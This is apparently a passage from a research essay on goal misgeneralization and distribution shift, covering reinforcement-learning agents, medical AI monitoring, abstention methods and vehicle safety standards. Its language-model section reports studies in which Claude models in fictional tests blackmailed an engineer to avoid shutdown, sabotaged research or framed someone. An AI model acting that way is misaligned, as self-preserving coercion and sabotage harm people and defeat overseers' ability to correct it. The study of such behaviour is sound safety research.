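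The third game shows a harmless case of goal misgeneralization. An agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the corner of the screen that displayed the keys it already had.

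This makes a robustness set harder to declare. The worst-case calculations for hospital models treat conditions such as the mix of patients or doctors' ordering habits as unaffected by the model. For an agent, the robustness set would also have to include the situations its own actions could create. Medical models can have a milder form of this problem, since a sepsis alarm affects treatment and treatment affects later readings, but a clinician decides how to act on the score.

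### Training on the situations with the most regret

If developers had known that CoinRun agents would learn to go right, they could have moved the coin. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose a way to find such situations without knowing the proxy goal beforehand. Their method measures regret, the reward that an agent fails to collect compared with the best possible agent. In a level θ, the regret of an agent π is

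G(π; θ) = max { V(π′; θ) : π′ any agent } − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected reward under the true goal. If the best agent would earn 0.9 and this one earns 0.2, its regret is 0.7.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A CoinRun level with the coin at the right-hand end is roughly non-distinguishing. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true reward more than C below the maximum. In a proxy-distinguishing shift, a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The danger of goal misgeneralization is greatest when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

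Ordinary reinforcement learning aims to maximize average reward over the training levels, but in practice it stops somewhat short of the maximum, say within ε. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, ordinary training could, though not necessarily will, return an agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short on the true goal. For example, suppose 1% of training levels separate the goals (α = 0.01) and training stops within 0.02 of the maximum. An agent that earns nothing in those levels loses at most 0.01 on average, which is within that margin, so training could still return it. If 95% of deployment levels separate the goals (β = 0.95) and C = 0.8, the agent could fall more than 0.76 short on the true goal in deployment.

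Minimax regret training instead looks for the agent with the lowest regret under the worst possible mixture of levels:

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

Here Λ is any distribution over the set Θ of possible levels. If the agent can see which level it is in, a perfect agent has zero regret everywhere, so the minimum is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε under every mixture of levels in Θ, and so also under the one in deployment. It therefore cannot fall more than ε short on the true goal. (If the agent sees only part of its surroundings, some regret may be unavoidable and the bound is looser.)

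Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated mouse in mazes on a 15-by-15 grid. The cheese was usually in the top left corner in one task and on a dish in another. The third task reused the keys and chests problem, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test. The share of training levels that separated the goals ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with comparisons in which none or all of them did.

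With ordinary training on a fixed mixture, separating levels had to make up about 10% of the mixture to avoid goal misgeneralization in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. The regret-based methods store the levels where the agent's regret seems highest and train on them repeatedly. In the corner task, all of these methods succeeded with 1% separating levels, and some with less.

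ACCEL, which also makes altered copies of the stored levels, gave the best results. With an exact calculation of regret, it was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. But the exact calculation used an algorithm that solved each maze, and developers of more complicated systems will rarely have such an algorithm. Without it, ACCEL estimated the best possible reward from the agent's highest score so far in that level. This version did worse than ordinary training in the key task. When chests are rare, the agent seldom gets a high score by chance, so the estimate was probably too low in the levels that mattered.

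### Whether this is still a declared-shift method

The guarantee covers every mixture of the levels in Θ and nothing else. It has the same form as the worst-case guarantees for hospital models, with these mixtures as the robustness set and regret as the loss. If no level in Θ has the cheese away from the corner, an agent that always goes to the corner has zero regret and is therefore optimal under minimax training.

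The experiments support this. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 levels separates the goals. After 100,000 random draws, the chance of having found at least one such level is 63%, and a method that stores and copies such a level can learn a lot from just one. If the share is zero, no number of draws will help. ACCEL could then prevent goal misgeneralization only if its random edits could create separating levels. In that case, the designers would have put the necessary change into the editing rules, whether or not they recognized its importance.

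Minimax regret is therefore a declared-shift method, but its declaration is easier to make than a handwritten list of shifts. A designer who lets the cheese appear anywhere has declared the change that matters without having to suspect that "go to the corner" is a proxy goal. The search for high regret then finds the levels that expose the proxy goal, however rare they are. A developer who writes the list by hand has to think of each entry and give it enough weight in training.

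Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that simulators and learned world models could supply a very wide range of training situations, possibly including some that no designer had pictured. But a developer who cannot say what such a model can generate cannot state the limits of the guarantee either, so the benefit would resemble that of broad training data. The method also needs a correct reward in each unusual situation. This is easy when the goal is to reach the cheese, but in medicine someone would have to know the right diagnosis or treatment for every generated case.

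Another approach is to let the agent keep learning after conditions change. *CoinRun* describes an agent that continued to learn on levels where the coin had been moved, without any reward information from those levels, and reports that it generalized to the correct goal. Because the agent needed experience of the changed levels, this learning could not have protected it on its first encounter with them.

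### Evidence from language models

The same ambiguity appears in language models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a model that judges how similar two sentences are. All had similar accuracy, but the correlation between their judgments and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some versions relied on gender stereotypes much more than others, though they didn't need to in order to reach that accuracy.

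*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models trained on the same examples of good behavior can adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they were trained on beforehand. The examples were therefore compatible with more than one set of values.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of correcting misbehavior in Claude, Anthropic's language model. In fictional tests, Claude models with access to email and other tools had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers measured how often a model gave in when tempted to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average.

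Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered its rate of misbehavior on the test only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this training lowered it to about 1%. But training on these test-like cases did not reduce misbehavior in separate, broader audits.

The researchers then tried training on conversations in which a user, not the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. Training on about 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations worked as well on the original test as training on 85 million tokens of test-like cases. The resulting model also did better in the broader audit, although its training looked much less like the test. These results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped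 a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misbehavior rose to 19%.

The analogy offers a plausible explanation. "Resist this kind of trap" and "act ethically" lead to the same behavior in test-like cases, so success there does not show which rule a model has learned. A rule that only recognizes traps is less useful for giving advice on many kinds of dilemma. But the experiments measured behavior and did not establish which rule any of the models followed.

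Kutasov and colleagues explain the original misbehavior differently. They think the earlier safety training, mostly ordinary conversations, left a gap that the model filled with patterns from its pretraining text, including science fiction about AI. In one test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Their explanation is closer to missing coverage than to a proxy goal that had earned the same reward, so the blackmail tests are not a clean language-model version of CoinRun.

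The advice result is still encouraging because it shows that training can improve behavior in situations quite unlike the training material, but it leaves open how far the improvement extends. Someone had to design each audit, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behavior in situations their tests miss. They also ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

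Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described poor generalization as a common problem in alignment training at Anthropic, where attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As this ability grows, developers will learn less from a model's written explanations about which rule it is following, and they will have a greater need for methods that examine its internal activity.

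## Safeguards that do not require naming the shift

A hospital can stop using a failing model without knowing why it fails. It can also send doubtful cases to a doctor, or limit the model to uses where mistakes do little harm. These precautions can help against unforeseen shifts because they don't require anyone to list the possible causes of failure. Someone still has to declare which warning signs to watch and who takes over when the model stops.

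### Counting errors

The most direct warning sign is the error rate. In the two-group example, a new scanner doubled the error in group B and so raised the overall error from 7% to 10%. Staff who compare the model's answers with confirmed diagnoses can notice this rise whatever caused it. The number of cases they need is about

n = [ (1.645·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

where p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one. The factor 1.645 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the rise. For a rise from 7% to 10%, n is about 500.

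If the hospital sees 20 patients a day, 500 cases take 25 days to collect, and the scanner causes about 15 extra errors in that time. If each diagnosis takes another 60 days to confirm, the scanner causes about 36 more errors before staff can run the test. The test will still miss the rise one time in five. A hospital that repeats the test every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed.

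Staff who monitor group B separately can find the problem sooner, because the group's error rate has risen from 15% to 30%. They need about 50 labeled cases from group B, which the first 250 patients would include. But the hospital must have recorded who belongs to group B, and staff must have thought to check. A breakdown by age may not reveal a fault that affects only patients with a certain implant.

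### Comparing new data with old

Shift detection can use unlabeled data, which are available immediately. It compares recent inputs, or the model's recent outputs, with a reference set from the period when developers tested the model. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, tried this in a simulation with 130,486 photographs of the retina. Their best method trains a second network to tell the reference images from the new ones. If the network does better than chance on images it was not trained on, the two sets differ. The method works without diagnosing the new patients or guessing what has changed.

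The researchers created each shift by filling the new set with a single kind of image. With 500 training images and 500 test images, the method always detected a shift to lower-quality photographs and a shift to patients with other eye diseases. It needed only about 150 images from each source to detect a shift to photographs too poor to interpret, which the reference set did not include. A shift to female patients was much harder to detect. With 1,000 training images, the detection rate was between 4% and 8%, about what false alarms alone would produce, and it reached 79% only with 30,000. Most real shifts would be less complete than these and therefore harder to detect.

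A real shift can also be harmless. The model that Koch and colleagues monitored was 94% accurate for women and 93% for men at deciding who needed a referral, so a change in the share of women would hardly have affected its accuracy. For patients with other eye diseases, the model's accuracy was lower (90% instead of 94%), but it found more of the cases needing referral (82% instead of 58%). An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, and staff need labeled cases to find out whether patients are worse off.

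How well a test detects a shift also depends on what it compares. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues compared two kinds of test on chest X-rays, one based on the diagnostic model's outputs and the other on features, the numbers a general-purpose image network uses to summarize each picture. With 1,000 new X-rays, the feature test always detected a change in the mix of scanners or in the share of women, but it detected a rise in pneumonia from 4% to 20% only 65% of the time. The output test was better at detecting the rise in pneumonia but much weaker on the other two shifts, and its average detection rate across all three was 60%. A hospital that monitors only outputs can therefore miss a change in how it acquires images. The two tests together detected nearly every shift.

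Monitoring outputs would probably have been enough to detect the problem in Aberdeen, where the scanner upgrade roughly tripled Mia's recall rate. Monitoring could fail if a new scanner raised some patients' scores and lowered others', because the overall distribution of scores might stay the same while the model made more mistakes.

Roschewitz and colleagues also try to identify the type of shift. Their method estimates how common the disease is among the new patients, then resamples the reference set to match. If the difference in features disappears, the cause was a change in prevalence (label shift); otherwise, the images themselves have changed, as in covariate shift. With 500 new images, the method identified label shift 91% of the time and covariate shift 87% of the time. It was right 75% of the time when both the share of women and the prevalence had changed.

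The method cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new population, and it never identifies concept shift as the cause. No comparison of unlabeled data can detect a pure concept shift. If doctors adopt a new definition of sepsis, the patients' records and the model's scores can look the same as before, even though more of the scores are wrong.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its own outputs. One of the simplest uses the model's confidence. Suppose a model is correct on 90% of the reference cases, and its confidence is above 0.7 in 90% of them. If its confidence is above 0.7 in only 80% of the new cases, the method estimates that it is correct on about 80% of them. Another method measures how often several models give the same answer, on the theory that models that agree more tend to be more accurate.

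*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods with 1,444 trained models and 29 sets of shifted data. It measured the correlation between each method's ranking of the models and their ranking by true accuracy. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means no relation, and a negative number means the method tended to rank better models lower. The table gives the results for the two methods just described and shows how many of the ten had a correlation above 0.7.

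| Shifted data | Confidence | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small photographs with synthetic corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Wildlife photographs from new camera locations | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tissue images from different hospitals | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays of women who were ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

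The methods work well on artificial corruption, which earlier studies used most often, but are unreliable on both medical datasets. Yu and colleagues suspect that overconfidence is the cause. For example, models trained on celebrity photographs confidently label blond men as not blond, because most of the blond people in the training photographs were women. A model that relies on such a shortcut can stay confident as its accuracy falls. In the two-group example, the confidence method would detect the extra errors only if the model's confidence fell on the new scanner's images.

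A hospital with a single model also needs more than a ranking, because a method can rank models perfectly and still overestimate the accuracy of all of them. The earlier argument about two worlds, one where the unfamiliar patients are all sick and one where they are all healthy, also applies. The unlabeled data are identical in both worlds, so any method gives the same estimate in both. These methods therefore depend on a declared link between confidence, or agreement, and being right.

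### Declining to answer

Abstention lets a model pass a case to a person or another procedure. If a model can decline, it can have a guarantee even when the new inputs are completely arbitrary, as Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond Perturbations*. Their algorithm, Rejectron, receives labeled training cases and an unlabeled batch of new cases. It first trains an ordinary classifier h. Then it works as follows:

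1. It searches for another rule that agrees with h on all the training cases but disagrees with h on many of the new ones.
2. Wherever the two rules disagree, it declines to answer.
3. It repeats the search among the remaining cases and stops when it finds no rule that disagrees with h on more than a small share of the batch.

This works because the true rule is one of the candidates. It agrees with h on the training cases, where h made no mistakes. If h were wrong about many of the cases it still answers, the true rule would disagree with h there, and the search could not have stopped.

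Let P be the distribution of the training cases and Q that of the new ones. With probability at least 1 − δ,

share of new cases that the model answers wrongly ≤ 2ε

share of cases from P that it declines ≤ ε

where ε = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n

Here n is the number of training cases and also the number of new ones, and d measures how flexible the permitted rules are. For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.10, so the model could be wrong on up to about 20% of the new cases. With 10 million cases of each kind, that limit falls to about 2.3%. Because these limits cover the worst case, the algorithm may do much better in practice. In a small experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on lowercase letters and tested it on a mixture of lowercase and capitals. A related algorithm abstained mostly on capitals and was highly accurate on the rest.

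The model may decline many new cases to meet this guarantee. The share it declines can be as high as ε plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the share of cases one would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. If 40% of a hospital's patients are of a kind absent from the training data and the rest are like the training patients, the model may decline a little over 40%. If all the patients are of a kind absent from the training data, it may decline all of them.

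Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, give this price directly. If an error costs 1 and declining costs α, a related algorithm has

expected cost per case ≤ α · (total variation distance) + 2d·log₂(3n)/n

With α = 0.1, a distance of 0.4 and the same 100,000 cases, the loss is at most about 0.044. The algorithm works without information about which patients are new. But the formula counts every declined case equally, which may be wrong in a crisis, because a doctor who can review ten extra patients a day may not have time for a hundred.

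Whether abstention helps depends on how accurate the fallback is. Suppose the model in the two-group example abstains on everyone in group B after the scanner changes, and doctors handle those cases instead. Group A makes up 80% of patients and has a 5% error rate, so it contributes 4 percentage points to the overall error. If doctors are wrong about 15% of group B, they add 3 points, and the total returns to 7%. If they are wrong about 35%, the total is 11%, which is worse than letting the model answer.

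Goldwasser and colleagues also assume that the rule linking inputs to correct answers stays the same and belongs to a known family of limited flexibility. A new scanner can break the first assumption. If healthy tissue on its images looks like diseased tissue did on the old ones, the same image now has a different correct answer, and the guarantee no longer applies. The researchers also warn that declining cases more often for some groups than for others can be harmful. When the training data leave out a group of people, they would prefer that developers collect better data or, in some cases, not use machine learning at all.

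### Rejecting a whole batch

Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest errors, and no efficient way to do this is known for many simple families of rules. To find faster algorithms, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, allow a cruder kind of refusal. The algorithm either accepts the whole batch of new cases and certifies low error on it, or rejects the whole batch. It must nearly always accept when the new and training inputs have the same distribution, so it cannot satisfy the definition by rejecting everything.

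One method compares the averages of the inputs, their squares and their products between the training data and the new batch. It rejects the batch if any of these averages differ too much. If they all match closely, a model from the right family that fits the training data must also do well on the batch. The method assumes nothing about the new inputs, but it requires training inputs with a convenient distribution, such as a multidimensional bell curve, and hospital records seldom have one.

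That requirement is hard to avoid. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that, without assumptions about the training distribution, an efficient algorithm for rejecting whole batches can be turned into one for choosing which cases to decline, which seems harder. Both tasks are then probably intractable even for rules that add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold, as many clinical risk scores do. The researchers found that an algorithm can learn such threshold rules efficiently if it can get the correct answer to any case it makes up before it receives the new data, but in medicine nobody can look up the true diagnosis of an invented patient.

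Progress has been quick when researchers make assumptions about the training data. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran et al., 2025) gives the first provably efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias et al., 2026) greatly reduces the computation needed to decline individual cases for several families of rules. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends abstention to systems that imitate a sequence of actions and may stop partway when their surroundings begin to respond differently. Such a system needs a safe way to stop, which is easier to arrange for a program that fills in forms than for a car on a freeway.

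### Why no detector recognizes everything unfamiliar

Developers often use a simpler tool, a detector trained only on familiar inputs that flags unfamiliar ones individually. Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that this task is not learnable in general. They call the task learnable if some training method, given enough familiar data, gets as close as desired to the best available detector, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are.

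The simplest obstacle is overlap. Suppose a temperature of 38°C is common both among familiar patients and among patients with a new disease. Whether a detector should flag that reading depends on how many of the new patients have it, and the familiar data contain no information about this. But Fang and colleagues show that learning can fail even without overlap. For standard neural networks, detection is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. (Digital images are finite in number, but there are far too many for this to be much help.)

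Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extend the impossibility result to detectors of every kind, but they also find assumptions that make detection possible. If every unfamiliar input differs from every familiar one by more than a known distance τ, a detector can accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. No unfamiliar input gets through, and the detector mistakenly flags fewer familiar ones as the training data grow. Developers do not have to describe the unfamiliar inputs, but they must declare τ. If they set it too high, unfamiliar inputs can pass as familiar. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of the original paper, advise against expecting any one detector to work everywhere.

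These proofs are consistent with the guarantee for Rejectron, because Rejectron examines a batch of the new cases and may answer an unfamiliar case as long as it answers correctly. A simpler detector has to recognize the case as unfamiliar without having seen anything like it. Even a perfect one would miss a rise in group B's share of patients, because each of those patients looks familiar.

### Limiting what the system may do

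An organization can also limit the harm from mistakes it fails to detect. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes how oversight loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

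The staged review can catch mistakes that nobody predicted, but only if they are common enough. If physicians find no serious mistake among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After 500 patients without one, it could be as high as about 0.6%. These figures apply only to patients like those reviewed. If different patients start to use the service later, the weekly sample has to reveal the problem. If that sample contains 20 prescriptions and 5% of all prescriptions are now harmful, there is a 64% chance each week that it includes at least one harmful prescription.

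The short list of treatments does not depend on detection, because the system cannot prescribe a drug that is not on the list, however it fails. Utah has therefore declared which treatments are acceptable, and how many patients are enough for each stage, without having to say how the system might fail. The remaining risk is that a listed treatment is wrong for a patient, or that the patient has something more serious than acne.

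Human review protects patients only when reviewers catch the model's mistakes. If a model is wrong about 10% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, 4% of cases still end in a mistake. If the reviewers come to trust the model and catch only 20%, 8% of cases do. People who work independently of the model are a stronger safeguard. When the session timeouts in Aberdeen kept images from reaching Mia, the usual two human readers still examined them, although nobody had foreseen the fault.

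A fallback also has to remain available. A rollback works only if the earlier version can cope with the new conditions, and a return to human work requires people who can do it. Michigan could pause its sepsis alerts because doctors and nurses were already caring for the patients. A screening program that has let half of its readers go, or a country with too few eye specialists, could not pause its AI as easily.

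Restricting a system to certain conditions can preserve most of its benefits while engineers investigate. In November 2026, several of Waymo's driverless cars entered a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), California barred the cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. The company said there were no injuries or collisions. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

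The same article reports Waymo's finding, from more than 270 million driverless miles, that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Cars with that average can still handle closures poorly, because closures make up too few of those miles to affect it much. The pause kept the cars out of freeway closures without anyone first having to establish why they had entered one. But it relied on the judgment that the danger was confined to freeways. City streets have construction closures too, so if the cars had misread the barriers rather than something specific to freeways, the problem would have remained there.

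## How to estimate the safety gained from a declared list

A hospital that buys a model with a guarantee against declared shifts will want to know how much safer its patients are. It can't work this out from the guarantee alone, which leaves out every shift not on the list. An estimate has to include the harm from both declared and undeclared shifts, with and without the method.

### Adding up the harm

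Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, according to the definition that ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization, uses for road vehicles. For deployment shifts, this gives

expected harm = D + U

D = Σ (frequency × harm) over the declared shifts

U = Σ (frequency × harm) over the undeclared shifts

If a method removes a share r of the declared harm D, and the undeclared harm U rises by a share v, total harm falls by rD − vU.

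In this invented example, 80 of every 100 harmful shifts are on the declared list and do 1 unit of harm each. The other 20 do 3 units each, so the average harm per shift is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 units. A method removes three quarters of the declared harm. The table shows how the result depends on what happens to the undeclared harm.

| Undeclared harm | Declared | Undeclared | Total | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
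| No method in use | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | – |
| Stays the same | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 43% |
| Rises by half because staff watch less | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 21% |
| Doubles | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0% |
| Falls by a fifth because some protection carries over | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 51% |

The list covers 80% of the shifts but only 57% of the harm. Even a perfect method would reduce total harm by at most 57%, unless it also helped with shifts outside the list.

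The sum also leaves out harm done under normal conditions. If the robust model is slightly less accurate in those conditions and does 0.3 units of extra harm between one shift and the next, the saving falls from 0.6 to 0.3, even if people stay as watchful as before.

Nobody knows the real values of the formula's inputs. Recall and adverse-event records can't show the split between declared and undeclared shifts, and there seems to be no study of which kind does more harm per shift. In the carry-over experiments, the extra protection ranged from almost none to a good deal, depending on how closely the new shift resembled the old ones. The formula is therefore most useful for finding out which assumptions a decision depends on.

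### The case for declaring shifts

The argument for relying on a list has three premises:

1. Common failures recur, so an entry based on one failure can prevent others.
2. People can audit a named assumption.
3. Developers can add each new failure to the list.

If all three hold, D should include a growing share of the harm, and the method should remove more of it over time.

The medical cases support the first premise. The model of mammography machine that caused trouble in Aberdeen was also a likely cause of the extra recalls in London. But the kind of failure is more likely to recur than its size, so a new entry on the list may still have the wrong limit.

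The second premise is the strongest. A hospital can check whether its scanner's software version is on a list, but not whether a model is "robust". Duan and colleagues recommend that researchers identify plausible shifts when they design a study, simulate data with those shifts, and report both average and worst-case results. An outsider can then repeat the test or object that the simulated shift was too small.

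The third premise depends on someone noticing the failure, finding the cause and publishing it. Even if it holds, the undeclared share could stay the same as the list gets longer, because a developer who adds a new input or moves a model to a new kind of clinic creates new ways to fail.

### How a list grows under ISO 21448

Road-vehicle engineers have a formal procedure for this in ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken. In one of its examples, an automatic emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The standard calls the circumstances that lead to the mistake a triggering condition. A triggering condition need not be a deployment shift, since similar signs could have appeared in the training data, but engineers can track both in the same way.

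The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. In the draft that ISO (2021) circulated for comment, Area 1 contains known safe scenarios, Area 2 contains known hazardous ones, and Area 3 contains unknown hazardous ones. Engineers try to move scenarios from Area 3 to Area 2 by discovering them, and from Area 2 to Area 1 by changing the vehicle or restricting its use. A scenario in Area 2 serves only as a warning and does not yet count as a declared shift.

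*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the steps. Engineers identify hazards, decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and search for weaknesses and triggering conditions. They modify the design if necessary, then test the known scenarios. They must also show that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, for example through exploratory driving and long-term fleet tests. After release, the manufacturer monitors vehicles in use and checks, among other things, whether its earlier estimate of the remaining risk was accurate. ISO added the clause on this phase in the 2022 edition.

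Simulation can reveal some scenarios to add to the list without an accident. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that turns triggering conditions such as clutter, narrow passages and blocked views into simulator layouts. If the navigation software breaks a safety limit in one of them, the system flags an Area 3 scenario. Safety engineers then record it as known and develop a remedy. This method can find only scenarios that the generator can produce and the simulator can represent.

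The test for unknown scenarios matters most to the harm calculation because it limits U without requiring a list of the scenarios in it. In the standard's example for emergency braking, unintended braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. Suppose human drivers cause one such collision per million kilometers. If unintended braking occurs at a constant rate of one per million kilometers, the chance of seeing none in 3 million kilometers is e⁻³, or about 5%. A test fleet that drives that far without unintended braking therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one per million kilometers, whatever the possible causes.

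Rarer harms require much longer tests. For an accident that human drivers have once in 200 million kilometers, the same calculation gives a test of 600 million kilometers. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the test driving and found that each had substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace road tests. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, but a deployment shift can change that rate. A fleet test therefore covers unnamed hazards under the conditions in which the fleet drove, as a held-out test set does for a medical model.

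*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) mentions research that found gaps in how the standard covers communication between automated vehicles and people outside them.

### The case against relying on the list

Critics can first question the estimated harm per undeclared shift. Developers tend to list shifts that are common and well understood, so the worst ones may be outside the list, and a short record may not include them. Suppose that 95% of undeclared shifts do 1 unit of harm and 5% do 41 units, which gives the average of 3 used above. A record of ten undeclared shifts has a 60% chance of including none of the large ones. If it includes none, an analyst would estimate the average at 1 and predict that the method cuts total harm by 60%, when the true figure is 43%.

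If using the method leaves the undeclared harm U unchanged, it saves 0.6 units per shift however severe the undeclared shifts are. When those shifts do 30 units of harm each instead of 3, the saving is only 9% of the total harm, but just as many patients benefit. With U that large, however, a rise of only 10% cancels the whole saving. The severity of the worst shifts therefore matters most if the guarantee also changes how people behave.

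Another objection is that developers usually add an entry to the list only after someone has been hurt. Simulations and silent trials can reveal problems earlier. In a silent trial in London, the team found the problem with Google's mammography system before the system's results could affect anyone's care.

An entry can protect everyone who meets the same shift later, even when the first failure does harm. Suppose 50 hospitals upgrade their scanners, one each month, and it takes three months to trace the first failure and publish a remedy. Three hospitals have upgraded by then, and the other 47 can benefit. If all 50 upgrade in the same week, the entry comes too late for all of them. Lists therefore help more with shifts that spread slowly, such as new equipment, than with shifts that arrive everywhere at once, such as a pandemic.

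Finally, people may think a certificate covers more than it does. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1999 study that found that a seal for a website's business and security practices led online shoppers to expect better products. Similarly, a nurse who hears that a sepsis model is "certified robust" may not know that the certificate covers changes in the patients' ages but not a new definition of sepsis.

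The obvious remedy is to print the limits next to the guarantee. We would need evidence to know whether people understand those limits and whether a guarantee makes people less careful.

### Whether assurance makes people less watchful

A small drop in vigilance can greatly increase the harm from undeclared shifts. If staff catch 40% of errors instead of 60%, that harm rises by half, because 60% of errors get through instead of 40%. The relative increase is larger for a very careful team, because a drop from 90% to 80% doubles the errors that get through.

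The closest evidence comes from *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026), in which 340 Americans saw different labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. When a label mentioned regulatory approval, the odds that a participant would seek a second opinion were 0.63 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.83). If 60% would otherwise have wanted one, about 49% would with the approval. Participants were also less likely to report doubts.

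Whether the developers had tested the app on outside data made no statistically significant difference to any of these answers, although such testing reveals more than approval does about how the app handles deployment shifts. The experiment measured what people intended to do about an imaginary device. Fewer second opinions could also be reasonable if approved devices are more accurate.

Tausch and colleagues came closer to testing a mathematical guarantee. They asked 520 people in Germany how much of an imaginary €100,000 inheritance they would let an adviser invest. Some people had a human adviser. The others had an AI adviser that came with no assurance, was certified, or had a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. The average investments with the three AI advisers were about €51,700, €54,500 and €56,000, respectively. These differences were small enough to be due to chance, and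 trust did not differ significantly either.

But people with the proven adviser were more confident that they understood how it worked and what its limits were, although a proof does little to explain an adviser to a layperson. They averaged 3.30 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.95 for people whose adviser had no assurance. The descriptions of the certified and proven advisers also stated what the assurance did not cover. This warning may have prevented excessive trust, but the experiment had no version without it for comparison.

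Evidence from clinicians is more limited. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, one doctor recalled a briefing on the system's high sensitivity and said it gave "mental reassurance" when a scan came back as normal. A guarantee might reduce checking in this way, but this is one person's account, and the reassurance may have been justified.

Many more studies concern automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 14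 percentage points lower than the others after adjustment. Because no group worked without AI, the trial can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

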